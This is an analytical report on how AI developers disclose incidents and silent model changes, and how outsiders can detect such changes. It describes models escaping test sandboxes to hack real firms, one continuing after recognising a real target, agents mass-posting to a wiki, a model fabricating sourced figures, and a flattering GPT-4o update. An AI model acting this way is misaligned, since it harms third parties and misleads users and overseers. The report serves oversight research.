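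Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic's conduct in July supports his claim, although he was speaking as a competitor. Its public account included the unflattering detail that one of its models, Opus 4.7, continued an attack after recognising that the target was probably real. However, Anthropic overstated its initiative by calling its search "proactive", since another company's accident had prompted it.

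### Google's reasons for saying nothing in public

Google made no public announcement until the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents. According to the Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google said disclosure was not warranted because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google compared the event to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems. The comparison is weak because the three companies had not invited anyone to look for weaknesses, as a company running a bug bounty does.

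ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also argued it didn't need to announce anything because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is better than Opus 4.7 managed, but only after getting into the companies' systems. The isolation had failed, and Google learned this two months later from a contractor.

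Google told the three companies and the federal authorities, so the people with systems to repair knew about the problem. Its silence affected others, such as a business deciding whether to let Gemini act unsupervised, or a legislator judging whether developers can contain their models. They had a weaker claim to be told, since the commitments of 2023 and 2024 concern reports on models and risks and don't clearly cover accidents during testing.

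By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed breaches during outside testing, so a reader could reasonably take Google's silence to mean that Gemini had not been involved. Google could have corrected that impression in a paragraph without naming the three companies. "No damage" is also an odd reason for secrecy, because a model that stops on its own is good news that other researchers would want to examine. Google's silence was probably misleading by August, though less harmful than OpenAI's silence towards Services Australia.

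### Results that developers save up

Break-ins usually have a victim who might complain, but OpenAI's six reports of 16 September were mostly about less noticeable misalignment. The company defines misalignment broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. In one case, a model failed to find some earnings figures, invented them, and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for.

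OpenAI discovered several of the cases weeks or months before publication, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It found the newest on 9 August, 38 days before publication, another on 9 July (69 days), and at least three on 25 May (114 days). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one model's misbehaviour to October 2025, so the public heard about it some eleven months later.

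OpenAI said its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or had included them in the system card for a new model. Combining cases saves work and gives readers more context, but with earlier disclosure, a developer with similar training methods could have started looking for the same faults in May.

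The six reports came with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure that the company had promised after a discovery by outsiders. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not made this public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

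Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* gives a target of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying third parties, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face attack in that group, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The deadlines therefore cover the cases where delay usually does least harm, but not the worst ones. Kwon promised the inquiry that OpenAI will now notify affected parties immediately, which fills part of that gap if the company keeps the promise. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits", and that the transparency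 laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events.

### What companies do with outsiders' findings

Publishing a result doesn't guarantee that the developer acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* is the largest attempt to find out how often developers do. It extracts 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

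The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of the 211 met their criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 (86%).

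Governments also did little in response to the adverse findings. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is best read as an upper limit on inaction, because a company counts as not having responded if it quietly retrains its model after an outside test or announces a new safeguard without crediting the tester. Companies have some reason to leave out the credit, since it draws attention to the original fault. Even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the other 77, or 43% of all 179, would have had no adequate response. Even a quiet fix is a failure of disclosure, because a hospital that reads about the flaw in an outside report can't tell whether the developer has fixed it.

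The study also depends on what outsiders published, so if a contract kept an evaluator's serious finding private, that finding is not among the 1,120.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see anything beyond the public product, and the terms of that permission limit what they can find. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and let them talk to staff. METR called this "an excellent precedent". But OpenAI asked both groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack but not the warnings of late May and 27 June, or the events of 19 July, when agents got into some of OpenAI's internal systems. Readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report for what happened outside that week.

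OpenAI announced in July that the two groups would publish the terms and scope of their work. Publishing these details helps because readers who know about the one-week limit won't mistake the groups' silence about June for a finding that nothing went wrong.

A contract can also let the developer read a draft before publication. Checking it for factual errors is harmless, and so is removing details that would help an attacker or identify a victim, provided the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing. But a right to approve the report can mislead readers, because the developer can block unfavourable findings. Suppose ten evaluators test a model and three of them find a serious problem. If the developer blocks two of those three reports, readers see one unfavourable report out of eight. The apparent rate of serious findings falls from 30% to 12.5%, even though everything published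 is true.

Delaying publication can have an effect similar to a veto. If the evaluator must wait some months after the model's launch to publish, customers will already have chosen it. Evaluators may also soften a report without being asked, because they want access to the next model.

Irregular also had commercial reasons for caution. It learned about the Gemini incidents by late July and told Google, but the public heard nothing for about seven weeks. A firm that tests models for several competing developers would risk its business by announcing one client's accident, even if its contracts allowed it to.

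People who have not signed an agreement with the developer can publish what they like. Hugging Face published its own analysis on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's report. It included lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems that OpenAI's report lacked. The researchers who found the wiki posts worked from the site's edit history. But these outsiders see only what the agents left on other people's computers, and they don't know what instructions the developer gave. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack also left out the prompt. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make developers publish both what their engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

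## How do deployed models change without users being told?

Developers keep changing models after release, often under the same name, so even a complete, promptly published system card can go out of date without its readers knowing. Some changes are deliberate and others are faults. A customer whose product starts giving worse answers can rarely tell which has happened.

### What can change behind one name

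A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Further training changes them and so produces a different model, even if the company keeps the old name. A user's question also passes through a lot of other software, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that changes to that software can alter the answer too. A snapshot is a version of a model that the developer promises to keep fixed, but the promise covers only some of these parts.

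| Part | Example of a change | Does a snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further on users' ratings | Yes |
| System prompt | The developer instructs its chat app to give shorter answers | Not in the developer's own apps; customers who build on the API normally write their own |
| Default reasoning effort | The app gives the model less time to think | Not in apps; API customers can often set it themselves |
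| Memory handling | The app discards earlier reasoning from a long session | Not in apps |
| Routing | The app passes some messages to another model | Not in apps; an API customer who names a snapshot should get it |
| Safeguard classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) | A filter starts blocking more biology questions | Not reliably |
| Numerical precision | The company stores the weights with fewer digits to save money | Companies seldom make this clear |
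| Serving faults | A bug corrupts some answers | No |

Anthropic makes one of the clearer promises about model changes. For its 4.6 generation and later, it says it will not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and will release any new version under a new ID. Short names for its earlier models are aliases, which Anthropic typically points to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. OpenAI warns customers in its API changelog that it will regularly update the snapshot behind at least one model.

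The same snapshot can also behave differently depending on who serves it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service by default adds content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have, so one may refuse a request that the other answers.

Precision matters because computers store only a limited number of digits. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.4012 and another 0.4009, rounding both to 0.40 creates a tie. The model may then pick the second word, which can change the rest of the answer. Most such differences are harmless, but a serious fault at Anthropic in 2025 began with one.

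### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a retrained one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make certain kinds of answers more or less likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

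Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the basis of the test results and user feedback. Nobody had run a launch test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

OpenAI disclosed the update in its *Model Release Notes*, where the entry for 25 April describes better memory and problem-solving, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that day that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality", according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). The Decoder reported that he also admitted the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. But OpenAI's note described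 a model that was better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes, so users had little reason to expect one that encouraged impulsive decisions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about a day. It explained the rollback to users on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and published a longer account on 2 May.

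OpenAI retrained the model deliberately but did not intend the flattery. It could not have announced a fault it hadn't recognised, but it could have disclosed the new reward signal and the testers' doubts. It conceded that its notes had said too little and that it had not "proactively" announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce future ChatGPT updates "whether 'subtle' or not", with their known limitations, which gave users a specific reason to expect notice.

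OpenAI has kept the promise unevenly. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after making the promise, it announced that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The release notes have no entry for that deployment. Since then, though, OpenAI has announced some small changes, including one that cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" from a model's replies.

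### Faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, Claude users began complaining that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

From 5 August, Anthropic misdirected about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how it distributed requests among servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A small error rate can affect many users, because someone who sends 50 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misdirected, has about a one-in-three chance of having at least one misdirected. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go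 to the same wrong server, so a user affected once was likely to be affected again.

A second fault, from 25 August, put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions and obvious errors into some code. The third emerged in late August 2025, when Anthropic removed a workaround it had installed after discovering in December 2024 that the most probable next word was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had traced that problem to steps that ran at different numerical precisions and could select different words as the most probable, and it had deployed what it believed was a proper fix. Removing the workaround exposed a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words.

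Anthropic made these engineering changes deliberately but did not intend to lower quality. It said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that claim, but Anthropic's account is more convincing than a denial alone because it includes dates, rates and a reproducible bug.

Users had been complaining since early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on the company's status page, announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes. Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

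Using a specific snapshot gave customers little protection from these faults. Anthropic told developers in *All models*, a 2025 documentation page, that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change". But misdirected Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's. A customer who followed all the documentation's recommendations could still get worse answers than someone using the same snapshot on another platform.

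### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI changed which model answered some ChatGPT messages. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a self-published study (lex-au, 2025), reports that users made the switching public on 27 September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that these topics went beyond the acute distress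 OpenAI had mentioned earlier. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle such messages and would route them to that model instead.

Paying users objected that they could not turn the system off or easily see when it switched. One called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

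OpenAI had a good reason for the router because its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. This justifies switching models, but not doing so without a visible label. Users who have just chosen a model from a menu have no reason to ask which one is answering. A researcher who used the app to study how GPT-4o responds to distress could have recorded another model's replies as GPT-4o's. The blog post of 2 September gave some warning, but the menu was still misleading for rerouted messages.

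### Claude Code's lower default effort

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium was slightly less intelligent and much faster for most tasks in the company's tests. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog inside the product.

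Many users complained that Anthropic had made the change quietly. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's reply that it had listed the change in its changelog and shown a pop-up. That complaint is therefore weak for Claude Code, although a pop-up is easy to close and forget. Some users of the desktop app and of Cowork, a related product, could not change the default at all. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April.

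On 26 March Anthropic made a second deliberate change, which had a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and explained it on 23 April. Its account does not mention notifying users of the intended change.

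A third change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later found a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

None of this affected the API, so customers who had built their own products on a snapshot kept the behaviour they had tested. Willison (2026) concluded that the software around the models, not the models themselves, had caused "complex but material problems". But the three changes may not explain every complaint. An analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, dated the start of the decline to late February, before the first change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading some of her data, because Anthropic had also stopped showing users the model's full reasoning.

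OpenAI made a similar change that winter and took longer to tell users. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because it had seen that users preferred faster replies. It also mistakenly shortened Extended, the setting for more thorough answers, and didn't restore it until 4 February, 25 days later. The release notes list all of these changes under 4 February.

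### The "Silent Updates" scorecard

These cases became known because users complained. In an August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall examined how much an outsider could find out from public documents and ordinary API access.

One study scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions covered topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and whether outsiders can monitor changes. Seven of them were about tracing a safety evaluation to the model on sale. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study.

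| Question about safety evaluations | Companies meeting it, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Does the report name the exact version tested? | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Can an outsider match the model answering through the API to its published evaluation? | 0 |
| Does the company repeat and republish the evaluation after an update? | 6 |
| Does it compare safety between versions? | 6 |
| Does it compare safety between tiers, such as standard and mini? | 6 |
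| Does it tie its content policy to particular versions? | 0 |
| Does it publish numerical safety results? | 7 |

Most of these companies therefore publish substantial safety results that outsiders can't connect to the product. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which dated API version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced each result. Anthropic did better by stating that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

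The question about matching a model to its evaluation sets a demanding standard, because a company would have to let outsiders verify that the weights, system prompt and filters in use are the ones it tested. Anthropic might pass a looser version that required only that customers be able to find the right report for a named model. The other zero, for content policies, is less worrying, because these policies mostly tell customers what they may do with a service, and one set of rules for every version is easier to follow.

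The scorecard's result for chatbots affects more people. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version is answering at a given time. OpenAI's router and the update that made its model more flattering both affected ChatGPT users, who could not switch to an earlier snapshot.

Eight of the nine companies have a changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so a customer who never read the changelog might not have known the model had changed. Six companies also have contract terms that prohibit or could discourage benchmarking, which makes it riskier for outsiders to run the statistical tests that can reveal a silent change.

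One person did all the scoring, although a co-author then checked the evidence. The study also measures only what the public can see, so a low score is not evidence that a company neglects safety or hides changes on purpose.

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague legal terms such as "substantial modification" with three triggers. A company would have to repeat its full safety evaluation if a change shifts the model's capabilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, or adds a new dangerous capability. It would have to update its documentation if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift too far. It would also have to log, within a fixed period, any change to a component such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing or the computing budget. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good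 faith.

A company can tie a test to an exact version of a model. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the files, so different files get a different code. A researcher can record the code and later query the same version again. Customers still have to trust the host to run the files it names, and the hash would not reveal a fault elsewhere in the system.

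The component trigger would have covered ChatGPT's router, Claude Code's lower effort setting and the 25-word limit. The drift trigger looks less dependable. OpenAI's test results looked good before it released the flattering update, and Anthropic's tests missed the faults in 2025 and at first failed to reproduce the problems in 2026. If a company discloses drift only after a test detects it, it may not tell users about the changes its tests are worst at detecting.

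### The case against announcing everything

Companies change these systems constantly, and most changes don't affect anyone's decisions. If a developer made 1,000 changes a year and 10 of them mattered, customers alerted to each one would soon stop reading the alerts. This is a strong argument against sending an alert for every change, but it has little force against a public log, which customers can search when something goes wrong. Companies already keep detailed logs of other matters. For example, the October 2026 entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* include a new way to pay for subscriptions in Vietnam.

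However, a change in behaviour is harder to describe than a payment method. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that they tended to prefer the new version but that it was still researching how to measure and explain such differences. That is a fair reason for a vague description, but the company can still tell users when the change happened, which part changed and what it was trying to achieve.

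Some safety fixes are too urgent to announce in advance. OpenAI was right to change GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night instead of giving customers a week's warning. But urgency only justifies delaying the notice, as OpenAI did when it told people two days later.

A notice can also help people who want to misuse a model. If a company announces that its filter now blocks a particular trick, attackers learn a trick that may still work on other models. The company could instead announce that it has tightened its cybersecurity filter and that some legitimate requests may now fail. A security firm that uses the model for defence would then know to retest its product, and an attacker would learn very little.

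### Which changes deserve a notice

The materiality standard from consumer and medical law suggests that a developer should notify users when knowing about a change might lead a reasonable user to retest the model, alter a setting or stop relying on the model for some purpose. Smaller changes can go in the log.

New weights nearly always meet this threshold, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody thought to test. They should come with a new version name and updated safety results, in chat apps as well as the API. The developer then doesn't have to guess how much harm each customer can accept. If the helpline from earlier learns that an update has raised the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 2.5%, it can work out that it should expect 250 a month, which is over its limit of 200.

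Whether a system prompt edit deserves a notice depends on its purpose. A new instruction about suicide or medical advice does, while one about when to use the image generator can go in the log. Anthropic's 25-word limit would probably have seemed too minor for a notice at the time, since no harm had shown up in testing. A log entry would still have given users somewhere to look when their results got worse.

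Lowering a model's default effort trades quality for speed, so developers should tell affected users when they do it, especially if users can't change it back. They should also tell users about changes to memory handling if the software will discard something users reasonably expect it to keep. When an app routes a message to a different model from the one the user chose, a label on the reply is better than a general announcement because it shows which answers came from the other model.

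Developers should announce a change to a safeguard classifier if it will block legitimate work or remove a protection that customers rely on. The announcement should describe the kind of request affected without giving the exact rule. Notice is even more important when a safeguard weakens an answer without refusing it, as one in Claude Fable 5 did, because the user sees no refusal. A change in numerical precision needs only a log entry unless the company's tests show a difference larger than the normal variation between runs.

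A developer can't announce a fault in how it serves a model in advance, so its duty to tell users begins when it has good evidence that something is wrong, even if it doesn't yet know why. In 2025 Anthropic reached that point by late August, when persistent complaints led it to open an investigation. A short public warning then would have given customers a reason to check their products while the engineers looked for the cause.

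## Can outsiders detect an unannounced change?

A developer's silence about an update does less harm if customers can easily discover the change themselves. For many models, outsiders can now detect a change very cheaply. Finding out whether the change matters is much harder, and outsiders may miss some changes however much they spend.

### Asking the same questions twice

The simplest way to detect a change is to send a model the same prompts at different times, with the same settings, and compare its answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. GPT-4 answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. The share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5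 improved at the prime number task.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour rather than the loss of ability many people took it to prove. The programs GPT-4 wrote in June failed largely because it had started putting formatting marks around them. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

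The mathematics test had a worse problem, since every number in the study's first version was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". A later version of the study added composites and still found the drop. But it drew them at random, so most were even or ended in 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with such obvious factors. The March model's 84% may therefore be due in large part to easy questions.

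The objection is right about GPT-4's ability, but software that ran the model's code directly would still have broken in June, even though the code itself had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this.

OpenAI had given the two versions different names and kept both available, so the researchers could compare them. When a developer silently redirects an alias, the old version may no longer be available. In that case, a customer who starts testing only after becoming suspicious has nothing to compare the new answers with.

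### How many answers does a test need?

Suppose a company suspects that its model now refuses 8% of legitimate requests, up from 5%. The number of answers it needs from each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). With these rates, n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055 independent answers from each period.

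With only 100 answers from each, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is √(0.1211 ÷ 100), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 3-point rise is smaller than that, and the test would detect it only about 14% of the time. A hundred questions were enough for Chen and colleagues because the fall from 21% to 5% was about three and a half standard errors.

The answers should come from many different prompts, since asking one question 1,055 times mostly measures how the model answers that question. At $3 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $12 per million output tokens, 1,055 prompts of 100 tokens with answers of 200 tokens would cost about $3.

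Judging the answers can cost far more. A program can spot most refusals, but the helpline would need clinicians to recognise harmful replies. The helpline would need about 1,200 conversations from each period to detect a rise in harmful replies from 1% to 2.5%.

### Comparing whole answers

A tester can check whether a model has changed without grading its answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of a model and the same number from the service they were checking. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which the tokens matched.

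Suppose that, on average, two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions, two answers from the service also match at 12, but an answer from the copy matches one from the service at only 9. The test adds the two averages within each group and subtracts twice the average between groups, which gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the models were identical, the result would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups many times, and count how often the result is at least 6.

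Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's released weights. Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, but the researchers say they didn't share the work with any of the companies before publication.

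Anyone can download Llama, so the researchers had a trusted copy. For a closed model, the tester has to compare new answers with ones saved earlier from the same service. This can show that the model has changed since then, but not that it was the right model to begin with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to be hard for a dishonest host to recognise, but it also requires an authentic copy of the model.

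Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that text-based tests can be poor at detecting small changes such as quantisation, which runs a model at lower numerical precision. On smaller models, the matching test usually caught quantisation little more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. Programs trained to distinguish a quantised model's writing from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Similar programs in earlier work had told different models apart about 98% of the time. When asked what they were, the models could usually name their family and maker, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about details such as size gave reliable answers.

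### Tracking probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some APIs reveal the most probable ones, usually as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded these figures over several requests. Later they did the same again, and for each token took the difference between the two averages:

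S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) ÷ k

If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 before and −0.7, −1.2 and −3.4 after, the differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so S is 0.3. Random splits again show whether a gap that large could arise by chance. The method can detect a single step of further training, partly because training usually changes all of a model's weights, which affects even its reply to "x".

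The researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for a total of more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models that anyone can download, and none were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its snapshots fixed. The study did not cover Anthropic or Google. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

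Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, revealed token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the model's answers. The tester looks for short prompts after which two next tokens are almost equally likely. To find them, the tester sets the model to always pick the most probable token and sends each candidate prompt three times. If the answers differ, the prompt is useful, because even a slight change to the model is likely to break the tie. The tester records which tokens appear in 50 answers and later checks whether one has disappeared.

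The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one, in which Together AI had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. The method fails when an API hides a model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. In a wider search for suitable prompts, the researchers left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excluded most flagship models.

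### Asking a model to pick a number

The newest test covers some of those flagships. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models and might substitute cheaper ones. The test asks a model to choose from a short list of items such as numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some items more often than others, so if the genuine model chooses the number 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers and the relay's model chooses it in 20 of 50, the gap is more than four standard errors.

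The test uses five such questions and combines the results so that one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. It distinguished all 16 models in the study from one another, including successive versions such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A customer who had saved enough answers could probably use it to detect when a developer had redirected an alias to a new version. But the test could also give a positive result if only a setting had changed.

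| Method | Requests per check | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting refusals (the example above) | 1,055 | 80% chance of catching a rise from 5% to 8% | About $3, plus judging |
| Matching whole answers (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 | Median 77.4% chance of catching changes such as quantisation | Under $1 |
| Revealed probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | 10 | Score of 0.915 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
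| Near-ties (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | 15 | Score of 0.9 | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Choosing from a list (Miao and colleagues) | 250 | Over 99.5% correct for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 |

A score of 1 means that a method separates changed models from unchanged ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because replacing a whole model is much easier to detect than one step of training. Only the first method shows whether the model has become more harmful. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a change in how the service displayed tokens.

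### Why more testing doesn't always help

A model can give different answers to the same question even when it has not changed. When Chen and colleagues ran the March version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions, 2.8% of its answers differed between runs, compared with 7% for the June version. The 27% difference between the March and June versions is convincing only because they had measured this ordinary variation. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 a year on an unchanged model. To avoid false alarms, the 2025 probability study reported only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations, so it probably missed smaller changes.

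Changes that affect only rare requests are harder to find. Retraining tends to leave traces throughout a model's output. Gao and colleagues trained a model on computer code and could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. But a separate filter or router may leave no trace until a message triggers it, so sending ChatGPT the letter "x" every hour would probably not have revealed the router for emotional conversations. If a new filter affects one ordinary request in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and must then notice that the answer is unusual. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that a pass on the matching test covers only the samples tested.

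Developers can also give different accounts different versions. Suppose a company tries a new version on 10% of its customers. A tester with one account has a 90% chance of being outside that group, and sending more prompts won't change that. Testers would need 22 randomly chosen accounts for a 90% chance of having at least one in the group. Testing through a chat app is harder still, because users usually can't hold the settings constant or remove the company's system prompt.

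None of these tests can show whether a change was accidental or deliberate, so they can't settle how much the developer is to blame. Outsiders could have measured the decline in Claude's answers in 2025, but the results would have looked much the same whether Anthropic had misdirected requests by accident or deliberately switched to a cheaper model.

Testing may also break a company's rules on benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Anthropic API in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

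### What only the developer can reveal

API customers who save answers in advance have a good chance of detecting new weights behind an alias, a substituted model, or a large change in refusals or length. They could also detect a lower default reasoning effort if it affected most of their requests. Chat users can notice a change as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but are unlikely to measure a subtler one. Both groups will often miss a filter on a rare topic, a trial on other people's accounts, or a brief fault.

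Even when a test detects a change, only the developer can reliably say which part changed, when, why, and whether it repeated its safety evaluations. Outsiders can guess at some of this by running more tests.

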